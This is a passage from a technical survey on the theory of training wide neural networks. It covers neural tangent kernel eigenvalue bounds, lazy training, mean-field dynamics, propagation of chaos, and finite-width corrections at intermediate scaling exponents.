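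The smallest eigenvalue can matter just as much. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, calculate that when two inputs of length 1 are separated by a small angle φ, their gradients are nearly equal and the smallest eigenvalue is of order φ. One near-duplicate pair in a large dataset is enough to make the smallest eigenvalue of the whole kernel matrix this small. If the eigenvalue is 0.01, the factor λ0^(−4) in the bound of Du and colleagues is 10^8. Marreddy and Liu quote a later bound that grows only as λ^(−2), a factor of 10^4 in this case.

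A small eigenvalue also makes the guaranteed speed of training far too pessimistic. Marreddy and Liu trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The bound based on the smallest eigenvalue was almost a flat line, while the actual loss fell quickly. The reason is that the bound allows for the worst case, in which the whole error lies along the slowest eigenvector. Real labels are kinder than that. For two similar inputs, the slow direction is the difference between their predictions, and similar images usually have similar labels, so there is little error in this direction to begin with. In trained networks Marreddy and Liu found that the squared error along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to its eigenvalue λ_i, apart from the top few. If one assumes this pattern, the loss after t steps is proportional to

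Σ_i λ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t),

which matched the measured curve closely. The formula is still a kernel-regime result for sufficiently wide networks. It corrects the speed, not the frozen features.

Convergence requires only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stay away from zero, not that the kernel stay fixed. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, use this for deep networks with smooth activations. They add random noise and a penalty on large weights to gradient flow, then bound how far the distribution of the weights can drift from the initial one, rather than confining the weights to a small ball. If the initial output is of order one, their conditions on the noise and the width together require a width of order (n/λ1)² up to logarithms, where λ1 is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel built from the first hidden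 layer's activations. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, λ1 typically does not shrink as n grows (if n is at most polynomial in the input dimension), so 1,000 examples require about a million neurons per layer, ignoring constants. The expected loss falls only to a positive floor, and lowering that floor by reducing the noise requires more width. In their experiments with standard parameterisation, the gradients of the output moved away from their initial values, so the theorem guarantees that training works without implying that it is a kernel method.

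For classification, the width requirement can be much weaker because the network only has to get the sign of the output right. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, replace the smallest eigenvalue with the margin by which the limiting kernel separates the two classes. To reach a test error of ε, their ReLU network needs about 1/ε² training examples and a width that grows only like a power of the logarithm of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Unlike the smallest eigenvalue, the margin depends on the labels, so it also distinguishes true labels from random ones.

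*Generalization Analysis of Online Stochastic Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2024) reports that, for regression on new data, an early proof for stochastic gradient descent with averaged weights needed a width exponential in the number of examples. A later analysis of gradient descent on the full dataset needed only a width polynomial in that number.

### Lazy training without large width

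Chizat and colleagues attribute the fixed features in these theorems to the model's output scale rather than its width. The output scale can make a model of any size lazy.

Even a model with a single weight can be lazy if its output scale is large. An example is f = B(w² − 1), where B is the fixed output scale. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is zero, and the target output is 1, which the model reaches at w = √(1 + 1/B). With B = 1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.41, and the kernel, which is (2Bw)², doubles. With B = 100, the weight moves only to 1.005, and the kernel grows by one per cent.

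The general criterion compares how quickly a gradient step reduces the loss with how quickly it changes the gradient of the output. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

κ = |f(0) − y| · |D²f| / |Df|²

is much smaller than 1, where f(0) is the initial output, Df its first derivative in the weights and D²f its second derivative. In the one-weight example κ = 1/(2B), which is 0.005 for B = 100. Multiplying any model by B multiplies both derivatives by B, so κ falls like 1/B as long as the initial output stays bounded. One can make the initial output exactly zero by giving each neuron a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight.

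Chizat and colleagues prove this for smooth models whose initial output is zero. They divide the loss by B² so that the output changes at a comparable speed as B varies. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by order 1/B and stay within order 1/B² of the linearised model's path, while the two models' outputs differ by order 1/B. These exponents do not depend on the number of weights.

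For a network with one hidden layer and output factor N^(−α), their estimate of κ becomes

κ ≲ N^(−1/2) + N^(α−1).

At α = 1/2, both terms shrink like N^(−1/2). For α between 1/2 and 1, the second term still goes to zero as N grows. At α = 1 it is of order one at every width, so the estimate does not imply laziness however wide the network is. If the output factor is written as A/N, α = 1/2 means A = √N, so widening the network makes it lazy by raising the output scale A.

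A large scale makes the model behave linearly, but lazy training still needs enough width to fit the data. A lazy model can fit arbitrary labels only if its gradients at the n training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least n weights. Chizat and colleagues prove that with too few weights, the lazy gradient flow still converges quickly, but in general only to a local minimum.

### Whether hidden activations still change at infinite width

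A recent paper questions whether features are really frozen at α = 1/2. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that although each hidden neuron stays close to its initial response, the layer as a whole does not. They consider the inner product of the last hidden layer's responses to two inputs,

h(x)·h(x′) = Σ_i h_i(x) h_i(x′),

and their proposition states that, with probability 1, it is not constant during training, even as the width of that layer goes to infinity.

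This is consistent with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, because the inner product is a sum over neurons and the kernel contains the same sum divided by N. Take N = 10,000 neurons with responses of size 1, each of which moves by 0.01. The inner product of a layer's responses to the same input is about 10,000, and training changes it by order 1. In the kernel, that becomes a change of order 0.0001. Similarly, the vector h has length about 100 and moves by a distance of about 1. The movement does not vanish as N grows, but it becomes negligible relative to the length of h. This is hard to see in the paper's proof, where the initial inner product is normalised but the changes are plain sums. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that the changes in individual activations shrink while their collective effect remains significant.

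The paper's experiment is harder to interpret. St-Arnaud and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on word data and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. Kernel theory predicts that as width grows, this distance stays roughly constant and each neuron changes less. But when the width increased from 10,000 to 30,000, the distance rose from 4.9 to 10.6, and the largest change in any single neuron rose from 0.096 to 0.138. These two runs therefore do not show the vanishing single-neuron changes that both the theorem and the paper's argument rely on.

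Without the neurons' collective movement, the layers below the last could not contribute to learning. In the example with 10,000 neurons, this movement changes the prediction by 1 because the individual changes line up with the signs of the output weights. A change of the same length in a random direction would typically alter the prediction by only about 0.01.

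## Exponent one: proofs that neurons become interacting particles

At α = 1, the output can change only if the distribution of neurons changes, so a theory of training needs an equation for how that distribution evolves.

### The mean-field equation

With the learning rate η = N, the output factor drops out of the gradient flow for a single neuron, which then moves down the slope of a landscape that all neurons share. For a position θ = (a, w), define

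Ψ(θ; ρ) = (1/n) Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j) a σ(w·x_j),

where f is the output of a network whose neurons have the distribution ρ. Then

dθ_i/dt = −∇Ψ(θ_i; ρ_t),

with ρ_t the empirical measure at time t. The value Ψ(θ; ρ) is the rate at which the loss would change if one added a little mass at θ, so it is negative wherever an extra neuron would help. In terms of the forces V and U between neurons, it equals V(θ) plus the average of U(θ, θ′) over all the other positions θ′.

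To turn N equations into one, take any smooth function φ of a neuron's position and follow its average over the network. By the chain rule,

d/dt ∫ φ dρ_t = −∫ ∇φ·∇Ψ dρ_t.

Integrating by parts and using the fact that φ is arbitrary gives

∂ρ_t/∂t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t)).

This is a continuity equation, which describes how a fluid moves when its mass is conserved. It is nonlinear because the landscape Ψ depends on where the mass is.

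Under gradient flow, the empirical measure of a network with only 50 neurons satisfies the equation exactly, as a statement about averages of φ. The width affects only the starting point, which is N random points for a finite network and the smooth distribution ρ_0 for an infinite one. Proving that the limit exists therefore means proving that two solutions with nearby starting points stay close.

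One case has an exact solution. Let the activation be the identity, with a single training example x = 1, y = 1, and let a and w start as independent standard Gaussians. The output is the average of a·w, and each neuron obeys

da/dt = (1 − f) w and dw/dt = (1 − f) a.

Adding and subtracting these equations shows that a + w grows by a factor e^s while a − w shrinks by the same factor, where s is the integral of 1 − f over time. The output is sinh(2s), and training stops when this reaches 1, at e^s = 1.55. By then the round cloud of neurons has become an ellipse, with standard deviation 1.55 along one diagonal and 0.64 along the other. At α = 1/2 with 10,000 neurons, stretching the cloud by half a per cent would raise the output by the same amount.

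### Steepest descent with a cost for transport

The equation also has a geometric reading. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that mass must travel to turn one into the other. Over a short time h, training moves ρ_t to approximately the distribution ρ that minimises

L(ρ) + W(ρ, ρ_t)²/(2h).

For N neurons of mass 1/N, setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives each neuron the step −h∇Ψ, which is ordinary gradient descent. Training is therefore steepest descent on the loss, with distance measured by transport. The loss falls at the rate ∫ |∇Ψ|² dρ_t, so it never rises.

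The loss is convex in ρ because the output is linear in ρ and the square is convex, but it is not convex in the weights. Suppose all the neurons of a tanh network sit at one position θ and the network fits the data perfectly. Since tanh is odd, moving them all to −θ gives the same function. A mixture with half the neurons at θ and half at −θ also fits perfectly, as convexity in ρ requires. But the shortest transport path from θ to −θ runs through zero, where the network outputs zero and the loss is high.

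Gradient descent cannot follow the straight line between two distributions of neurons, because neurons do not "teleport", as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) puts it. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch as the main obstacle to proving convergence. The standard theorems about Wasserstein gradient flows assume that the loss is convex along transport paths, which is typically not true of neural networks.

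### Different distributions, same function

Convexity also does not guarantee that the best distribution is unique. Neurons with a = 0 contribute nothing, so their input weights are arbitrary. In a tanh network, a neuron's contribution stays the same if both a and w change sign. In a ReLU network, it stays the same if w is multiplied by a positive number and a is divided by the same number.

*Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (Xodarev, 2025) states a theorem that, for activations that are analytic and not polynomial, two distributions give the same function exactly when their active parts agree up to these symmetries. The active parts must be compared by total output weight, since a network with half its neurons at a = 2 and half at a = 0 matches one with all of them at a = 1.

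Even then, the statement needs further restrictions. If neurons have an offset b, the identity

tanh(z) = ∫ tanh(2z + b) db/(π cosh b)

shows that a continuous spread of steep neurons can do exactly the work of a single gentler one, and no symmetry of an individual neuron connects the two. Uniqueness is more plausible for distributions on finitely many distinct neurons. In general, knowing the function that a mean-field network has learned does not reveal where its neurons are.

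### How close a finite network stays to the limit

The four groups of 2018 proved that networks trained by gradient descent approach the mean-field equation as N grows. This result is a law of large numbers for a whole training run, and the usual proof is a coupling argument.

Draw N initial neurons from ρ_0 and give each one an imaginary twin at the same position. The real neurons move in the landscape that they create together. The twins move in the landscape of the infinite network, which they do not influence, so they remain independent of one another. Let Δ be the typical distance between a neuron and its twin. Two effects make it grow. First, N independent samples represent ρ_t only to within about 1/√N, which puts an error of this size in the velocities. Second, a neuron that has drifted away from its twin feels a different slope, and the difference is at most some constant K times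 the drift. Together,

dΔ/dt ≤ KΔ + C/√N, and therefore Δ(t) ≤ (C/(K√N)) (e^(Kt) − 1).

The last step is Grönwall's inequality. For a fixed training time, the bound vanishes as N grows.

The first quantitative version, which Mei and colleagues proved in 2018, required many more neurons than the number D of weights per neuron. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* removes this condition. Its main theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with step size ε that uses each example once. If only the input weights train, then up to time T the expected squared error of the network differs from that of the limit by at most

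K e^(KT) [ (√(log N) + z)/√N + (√(D + log N) + z) √ε ]

with probability at least 1 − e^(−z²). The constant K depends on bounds for the activation, the data and the initial weights, but not on D. The dimension appears only next to the step size, which must be much smaller than 1/D. Since the number of steps is T/ε, the number of examples needed is of order D.

The paper applies its bound to classifying two classes of Gaussian data with the same mean but different spreads. The 2018 theorem guaranteed near-optimal classification with a number of neurons proportional to the input dimension d. The newer bound requires only a constant number of neurons, while the number of examples stays proportional to d.

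Training the output weights as well weakens the bound, because these weights can grow and a neuron with a large output weight is more sensitive to errors. The factor e^(KT) becomes e^(KT³), so the bound is useful only up to times of order (log N)^(1/3) instead of log N.

### Fluctuations of order 1/√N

A central limit theorem describes the remaining error. At α = 1 the output of a wide network is approximately

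f_N(x, t) ≈ f(x, t) + G_t(x)/√N,

where f is the mean-field output and G_t is a random Gaussian function. With 10,000 neurons, the random part is about one per cent. Part of it comes from the random initial weights. Stochastic gradient descent adds a part of the same order: in the time units of Yu and Spiliopoulos, each of N steps moves a weight by about 1/N, and the independent errors of these steps add up to about √N/N.

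In the example with the identity activation, one can calculate the fluctuations by hand. The initial output is the average of N products a·w, with a standard deviation of 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. By the end of training, every network outputs exactly 1, so the output no longer varies. The neurons still differ from one network to the next because each cloud had to be stretched by a slightly different amount to reach the target. The final value of s varies with a standard deviation of about 0.6/√N.

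Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, report a general result of this kind by Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues from 2020. If the loss of the infinite network falls at least as fast as t^(−4), the squared fluctuation of the output, multiplied by N and averaged over time, stays bounded however long training lasts. The theorem takes the limit N → ∞ before t → ∞, so it gives no guarantee for a network of a particular width.

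### Kernel dynamics inside the mean-field equation

The mean-field equation contains the kernel limit as a special case. At α = 1 with η = N, the errors on the training examples obey

dr/dt = −(1/n) K_ρ r,

where K_ρ is the neural tangent kernel without its factor 1/N, averaged over the current distribution of neurons.

Now multiply the output by a constant A, and choose the unit of time so that the equation for r keeps its form. The equation for the neurons becomes

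∂ρ_t/∂t = (1/A) ∇·(ρ_t ∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t)).

The factor 1/A slows the neurons, so for large A one can replace K_ρ by its initial value. With fixed output weights, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari bound the resulting error in the output at time t by a constant times D^(3/2) t²/A. Keeping the same bound for twice as long therefore requires an output scale A four times as large. For a fixed A, training begins with kernel behaviour and shows full mean-field behaviour later.

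In the identity example, the output with multiplier A is A sinh(2s), and the kernel grows during training by a factor of √(1 + 1/A²). This is an increase of 41 per cent for A = 1, 0.5 per cent for A = 10 and 0.005 per cent for A = 100. The general theorem takes the width to infinity before A, so it does not directly cover α = 1/2, where A and the width grow together.

### Propagation of chaos over long training times

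Probabilists call the independence of particles "chaos". The neurons start as independent draws, and propagation of chaos means that any fixed number of them remain nearly independent during training, even though they all interact. The coupling argument proves this for short times. With C = K = 1 and 10,000 neurons, the bound on Δ is 0.017 at time 1, but it reaches 1 at about time 4.6 and is uninformative after that. Widening the network to 100 million neurons only delays this until about time 9.2.

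The exponential growth comes from assuming that the landscape always pulls neurons and their twins apart as strongly as possible. For some training problems, this assumption is far too pessimistic. Suppose the label depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional input, and let z be a neuron's overlap with that direction. For random initial weights, z is about 1/√d. For certain targets, the neuron gets almost no signal until z is sizeable, and a simplified model of its motion is dz/dt = z³.

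With d = 100, z starts at 0.1 and takes about 50 time units to reach 1. The slope of the velocity, 3z², is at most 3, so Grönwall's inequality bounds error growth only by a factor of e^150, roughly 10^65. The true factor is 1,000, or d^(3/2), because in one dimension the gap between two nearby solutions grows in proportion to their velocity, which rises from 0.001 to 1.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) prove this observation for interacting neurons in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*. For targets that depend on a single direction, they show that errors in a neuron's position grow quickly only while the neuron moves quickly. A finite network can then follow the infinite one until it has learned the target, using a number of neurons and examples polynomial in d, even if learning takes time polynomial in d. Earlier bounds of this type held only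 up to times of order log d, except for one result for a special architecture.

Glasgow and colleagues' general theorem requires that the landscape be strongly convex near the neurons that define the target, and that disturbing one neuron have little effect on the average neuron. The network's input weights stay on a sphere, and it has no trainable output weights. They doubt that all of these conditions are necessary.

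The result of Glasgow and Bruna holds for all times and does not need strong convexity. It uses the fact that Ψ is proportional to the remaining errors. As the infinite network's loss L_t falls, the landscape flattens, and its power to separate a neuron from its twin is at most a constant C times √L_t. The interactions between neurons can only damp the differences. Over the whole of training, errors therefore grow by at most

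exp(C ∫ √L_t dt).

If the loss falls like (1 + t)^(−4), the integral is 1 and the factor never exceeds e^C. If it falls like (1 + t)^(−2), the integral is log(1 + t), which grows without limit. This is why the theorem requires the loss to fall faster than t^(−2).

Controlling this growth is not enough, because the sampling error of order 1/√N pushes the neurons throughout training, and their positions may keep drifting away from their twins. Glasgow and Bruna show that the output is less sensitive, because any push that noticeably changes it meets a restoring force from the other neurons. They apply this argument up to a time of order N^(1/6). After that, both networks have a small loss that cannot rise again, so their outputs stay close to the target and therefore to each other.

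If the loss falls like t^(−c) with c above 2, the squared difference between the two outputs is at all times at most of order N^(−min(1, c/6)), times a factor polynomial in d. The natural rate 1/N therefore requires c to be at least 6. Training may begin with a slow phase of length up to order log d. The number of neurons, examples and steps needed to reach a loss of δ is then polynomial in d and 1/δ. The proof assumes a smooth activation. The authors expect it to extend to trained output weights but have not fully checked this.

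### When training reaches a global minimum

Staying close to the infinite network helps only if the infinite network learns the data. Training stops when ∇Ψ is zero wherever there are neurons. A global minimum also requires that no neuron placed anywhere could reduce the loss. For example, if all neurons start at the same position, they always move together, and the network can never do better than a single neuron.

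Chizat and Bach close this gap for ReLU-type networks in which both layers train. Suppose that training converges to a distribution that is not a global minimum. Then Ψ is negative for some direction of (a, w). Multiplying a and w by a positive number c multiplies Ψ by c², and this implies that a neuron pointing in that direction satisfies

d|θ|²/dt = −4Ψ(θ),

with the right-hand side positive and proportional to |θ|². Its weights grow exponentially, which contradicts the assumption that training converges. The argument needs some neurons near the bad direction, so the initial distribution must cover all directions. The continuous motion of the neurons then prevents any direction from becoming empty.

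This theorem assumes that training converges and proves only that the limit is good, without giving a convergence rate or the required width. It also depends on the output weights, which let each neuron grow or shrink and so act like a direction with adjustable mass. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover flows that transport a fixed amount of mass per neuron. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) states the ReLU result for any initial distribution with a density and names the required width as the main open problem.

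Adding noise removes the need to assume convergence. In mean-field Langevin dynamics, every neuron receives independent Gaussian noise of strength λ at each step, together with a penalty that keeps its weights from growing too large. If Ψ includes the penalty, the equation becomes

∂ρ_t/∂t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇Ψ) + λ ∇²ρ_t.

The noise spreads neurons everywhere, so no useful position stays empty. The equation is still a Wasserstein gradient flow, but it now minimises the penalised loss minus λ times the entropy of ρ. This objective has a unique minimiser, and the flow converges to it exponentially fast.

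The guaranteed convergence becomes very slow when λ is small. Takakura and Suzuki (2024), in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, prove that the distance from the minimum value shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2κλt). Here κ is a log-Sobolev constant, which measures how easily noise carries neurons across the landscape. Their guaranteed value of κ has the form e^(−C/λ²). With C = 2 and all other constants equal to 1, the guaranteed time scale 1/(2κλ) is about 4 for λ = 1, about 3,000 for λ = 0.5 and more than 10^87 for λ = 0.1. Actual training may be much faster. A large λ avoids this slow guarantee but moves the minimum away from the best fit to the data.

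With noise, one can bound the discretisation error of finite networks by order 1/N at all times. Glasgow and colleagues observe that the training time then becomes exponential instead of the width. Xodarev also obtains a rate of 1/N for all times by assuming a log-Sobolev inequality. Noise can make trained output weights arbitrarily large, so many proofs fix these weights or clip the output. Takakura and Suzuki instead train the output weights so much faster than the input weights that the output weights are always at their optimum.

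Without noise, convergence rates have been proved only recently and only locally. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues prove that the loss of an infinite ReLU network falls like a power of time if the network starts close to a sufficiently smooth target distribution. Before their work, it was unknown whether the flow converges even from such a start.

A related model on a torus shows why convergence follows a power law rather than an exponential. In this model, the difference between the current and target distributions can be split into waves. In the version that corresponds to ReLU networks with three inputs, a wave with frequency k decays at a rate proportional to k^(−3), so a wave ten times as fine takes a thousand times as long to disappear. Fine waves decay slowly because they hardly affect the output. Smooth targets contain little fine structure, so training on them converges faster.

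These rates determine whether the all-times bound of Glasgow and Bruna could apply. In two dimensions, they report a local rate of t^(−(γ+1)), where γ measures the smoothness of the target distribution. The bound requires γ above 1. Their simulations with 32,768 ReLU neurons agree with this. In two dimensions, the integral of √L_t kept growing for γ = 1 but levelled off for smoother targets. In 128 dimensions, it levelled off even for γ = 1. The theorem assumes a smooth activation, so these ReLU simulations test its condition on the loss but not its conclusion.

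For noiseless training with general data, no one has yet proved that an infinite network started from ordinary random weights converges, except in special cases and close to the kernel regime. A clean rate may require nearby starting points, since finite ReLU networks can have strict local minima that are not global. There is also no general bound on the width needed to guarantee a global minimum. Even when the infinite network converges, the guarantee that polynomial width is enough for all times fails if the loss of the infinite network falls more slowly than t^(−2), as Glasgow and Bruna expect for many practical tasks. They leave open whether a better proof could cover such tasks or whether finite networks can actually drift away from the limit.

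## Exponents strictly between one half and one

At any fixed exponent between 1/2 and 1, the infinite-width limit is again a kernel method, so an infinitely wide network fits its training data. Yu and Spiliopoulos prove this for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation function. There is no equally general proof for α = 1.

### The limit at a fixed exponent

Yu and Spiliopoulos train both layers by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of n examples. One unit of time consists of N steps, each with a learning rate of order N^(−2(1−α)). As N grows with α fixed, the output converges over any finite training time to the solution of

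df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j Θ∞(x, x_j) (f(x_j) − y_j), with f(x) = 0 at time zero.

The equation and the kernel Θ∞ are the same as at α = 1/2, and only the starting point differs. Let y be the vector of labels and G the Gaussian vector of initial outputs at α = 1/2. On the training inputs, the solutions are

f(t) = y − e^(−Θ∞t/n) y for α between 1/2 and 1, and

f(t) = y − e^(−Θ∞t/n) (y − G) for α = 1/2.

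If the activation is not a polynomial and no two training inputs are parallel, the kernel matrix is positive definite and both solutions approach the labels as t goes to infinity.

By the same theorem, the empirical measure stays at its initial value. This is consistent with the counting argument, in which each neuron's weights move by only about N^(−(1−α)). The output still changes, as it does at α = 1/2, because a growing factor, here N^(1−α), multiplies the integral over the measure.

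In the infinite-width limit, the distribution of neurons is frozen for every α below 1 and moves at α = 1. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues puts the boundary at an output factor of exactly 1/N, because these networks become lazy whenever N times the output factor grows without bound. This condition covers N^(−α) for every α below 1 and even (log N)/N, which is only about nine times 1/N at a width of 10,000.

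Golikov found the same limit independently. He assumed that every quantity in training scales as a power of the width, worked out the exponents with rules that he admits are not mathematically correct, and checked them numerically. His networks used leaky ReLU and full gradient steps rather than many tiny ones. All exponents between 1/2 and 1 led to a single "intermediate" limit, in which the function starts at zero and the kernel is constant. In his later paper, where the learning rate can scale freely, he found only 13 distinct limits in which the network keeps learning at a sensible rate, and all the intermediate scalings share one of them.

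Intermediate exponents are convenient for proofs because they remove the random initial function without making the neurons move. *PDE-constrained Models with Neural Network Terms* (2021), which studies differential equations that contain a neural network, uses exponents between 1/2 and 1 for this reason. At either endpoint, extra terms seem to survive in the limit and would need separate analysis. *Global Convergence of Adjoint-Optimized Neural PDEs* (2025) uses the same range and bounds the movement of the output weights by order N^(−(1−α)). *Global Convergence of DGM and PINN Algorithms for Solving Nonlinear PDEs* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve a differential equation, also relies on a bound on weight movement that vanishes as width grows.

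### Corrections at finite width

A finite network deviates from the limit partly because it starts from a random function of size N^(−(α−1/2)) instead of zero. Its weights also move by about N^(−(1−α)), which changes the kernel and therefore the path of the output. Yu and Spiliopoulos combine these effects in an expansion for the output on the training inputs:

f_N(t) ≈ f(t) + N^(−(1−α)) Q_1(t) + N^(−2(1−α)) Q_2(t) + … + N^(−(α−1/2)) e^(−Θ∞t/n) G.

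The functions Q_j are deterministic and do not depend on N or α. The sum includes only the deterministic corrections that are larger than the random term. The first of them satisfies

dQ_1/dt = −(1/n) [Θ∞ Q_1 + Θ_1(t) (f − y)],

where N^(−(1−α)) Θ_1(t) is the leading change in the kernel. Stochastic gradient descent adds noise of order N^(−1/2). This is smaller than the random term for every α below 1 and reaches the same order only at α = 1.

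The j-th deterministic correction has the same order as the random term when

j(1 − α) = α − 1/2, or α = (2j + 1)/(2j + 2).

This gives the thresholds 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8 for the first three corrections. With 10,000 neurons and every constant set to 1, the sizes are:

| α | First correction, N^(−(1−α)) | Second correction, N^(−2(1−α)) | Random term, N^(−(α−1/2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 0.398 |
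| 3/4 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.158 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| 5/6 | 0.215 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 0.398 | 0.158 | 0.025 |

At α = 0.8, the random term is smaller than the first correction but larger than the second. The expansion therefore consists of the kernel limit, a deterministic correction of about 0.158 and a random term of about 0.063. The second correction, 0.025, is part of the neglected remainder. None of these terms is tiny at this width, and reducing the first correction to 0.01 would take 10 billion neurons.

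Yu and Spiliopoulos prove the first two orders of the series. For α up to 5/6, this covers every term down to the random one. Above 5/6, their theorems give Q_1 and Q_2 but not the random term. They derive the higher orders, and therefore the threshold 7/8 and all later ones, by substituting the series into the training equations and matching powers of N. This calculation is not a rigorous proof, but they say the proofs for the first two orders would extend by induction. *Normalization effects on deep neural networks* (2022) finds the same thresholds for the exponent of a deep network's last layer.

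### When the first correction vanishes

For the most common initialisations, the first correction is exactly zero. Every term in the formula for Θ_1(t) contains either the average of the initial output weights a_i, which is zero by assumption, or the average of their cubes, which is zero for any symmetric distribution, such as random signs. In the formal expansion, symmetry removes all the odd-numbered corrections, because changing the sign of N^(−(1−α)) has the same effect as changing the sign of every output weight, which leaves a symmetric distribution unchanged.

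With symmetric output weights, the random term remains the largest up to α = 5/6 instead of 3/4. At α = 0.8 and N = 10,000, the correction of 0.158 disappears, leaving the random term of 0.063 and a deterministic correction of about 0.025.

Symmetry also changes which exponent brings a finite network closest to its limit. Without symmetry, the larger of the two leading error terms is smallest at α = 3/4, where both have order N^(−1/4). Symmetry moves the best exponent to 5/6 and reduces the order to N^(−1/3). For 10,000 neurons, these orders are 0.1 and about 0.046.

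The earlier example with the identity activation and one training example (x = 1, y = 1) also has an exact formula here. Leaving out random fluctuations, the output obeys

df/dt = 2(1 − f) √(1 + f² N^(−2(1−α))).

The square root is the factor by which the kernel grows, and it contains only even powers of N^(−(1−α)). For α below 1, this factor tends to 1 as N grows, which leaves the kernel equation df/dt = 2(1 − f). At α = 0.8 and N = 10,000, the kernel grows by 1.2 per cent by the end of training.

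Golikov's results fit the same pattern. He splits the trained output into a part that uses only the initial weights, parts that contain the change in one layer, and a part that contains the changes in both layers. At α = 3/4, the initial part shrinks like N^(−1/4), the single-layer parts stay of order one, and the joint part shrinks like N^(−1/2). The joint part shrinks like 1/N at α = 1/2 and does not shrink at α = 1, so it scales as N^(−2(1−α)) at all three exponents. This is the order of the first deterministic term that does not vanish for his Gaussian weights.

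He argues that an infinite-width limit resembles a real network more closely when fewer of these parts vanish. By this standard the intermediate limit is the worst of the three, because it loses both the initial function and the joint change. The mean-field limit keeps all the parts once training has begun, and in his experiment it followed the training of a 128-neuron network most closely.

### The claim about bias and variance

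Bias is the systematic error of a method's average prediction, and variance is the scatter of its predictions around that average. More flexible models often have less bias but more variance. Yu and Spiliopoulos conclude that, to leading order in N, wide networks do not have this trade-off, since both bias and variance fall as width and training time increase at a fixed exponent.

On the training inputs, this follows from the expansion. The variance is of order N^(−(2α−1)) and decays exponentially with time. The corrections Q_1 and Q_2 also decay to zero, with upper bounds proportional to (1 + t) e^(−λt) and (1 + t + t²) e^(−λt), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix in suitable units. These bounds can rise for a long time before they fall. For example, with λ = 0.1, the bound for Q_1 peaks around time 9 at four times its initial value, and the bound for Q_2 peaks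 around time 19 at nearly 60 times its initial value.

The theorems take the width to infinity before the training time, as in Sirignano and Spiliopoulos's proof at α = 1/2, so they do not guarantee that the expansion stays accurate for a particular network at all training times. They also keep the dataset fixed as the width grows. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* warns that a similar limit, with a fixed input dimension, batch size and number of steps, overestimates performance when the dataset is large relative to the model.

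We can infer little about test error from this result. The usual bias–variance decomposition averages over training sets, whereas here only the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Bias is also measured here against the given labels, so a network that perfectly memorises mislabelled images has no bias.

The decay applies only to the training inputs. With the identity activation, if a new input is orthogonal to all the training inputs, the limiting kernel between them is zero, so in the limit training never changes the prediction at the new input. For α above 1/2, that prediction stays at zero, whatever the correct answer is. If the correct answer is not zero, widening the network reduces the variance of the prediction but does not remove the error.

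For α = 1/2, *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives formulas for the mean and variance of the prediction at a test input after unlimited training. A larger exponent shrinks the random term, which multiplies this variance by N^(−(2α−1)), or 0.01 when α = 3/4 and N = 10,000. Networks with different random seeds then disagree less, but they may still all share the same error.

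At a fixed width, raising α reduces the random term but enlarges the deterministic corrections, as Yu and Spiliopoulos note. With 10,000 neurons, going from α = 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the order of the variance from 0.158 to 0.0006 and raises the order of the second correction from 0.0006 to 0.158. Calling these corrections "bias" can be misleading, because they include the effect of the neurons' movement and so of any features a finite network learns. They are errors relative to the kernel limit, and they could make predictions on new data better or worse. The expansion therefore does not explain why test accuracy rose with α in Yu and Spiliopoulos's image-classification runs.

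### Letting the exponent approach one

The expansion holds for each fixed α as N grows, but its accuracy is not uniform in α. The number of deterministic corrections larger than the random term grows without limit as α approaches 1. At α = 0.99 there are 48 of them, and with 10,000 neurons the power of N multiplying each correction is 0.91 times the previous one, so the first few terms are a poor approximation.

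The limits α → 1 and N → ∞ do not commute. If α tends to 1 first, at a fixed width N and number of steps, the network becomes the network with α = 1, and letting N grow then gives the mean-field limit, in which the neurons move. If N goes to infinity first, the neurons are frozen because α is still below 1.

In the example with the identity activation, the kernel grows by 41 per cent at α = 1. At α = 0.99, it grows by 35 per cent with 10,000 neurons but does not grow with infinitely many. The 10,000-neuron network is therefore much closer to the mean-field limit than to its own infinite-width limit.

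Yu and Spiliopoulos observe that the full series is nevertheless consistent with the mean-field equation, because at α = 1 every power N^(−j(1−α)) equals 1 and the corrections formally sum to the mean-field dynamics. They suggest that one might study the harder case α = 1 through exponents just below it, but leave this to future work. One obstacle is that the series may not converge. In the same example with a label of 2 instead of 1, the mean-field equation contains the factor √(1 + f²), whose power series diverges once the output f exceeds 1. The equation itself remains well defined beyond that point, and f goes on to reach 2.

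### Giving neurons different scales

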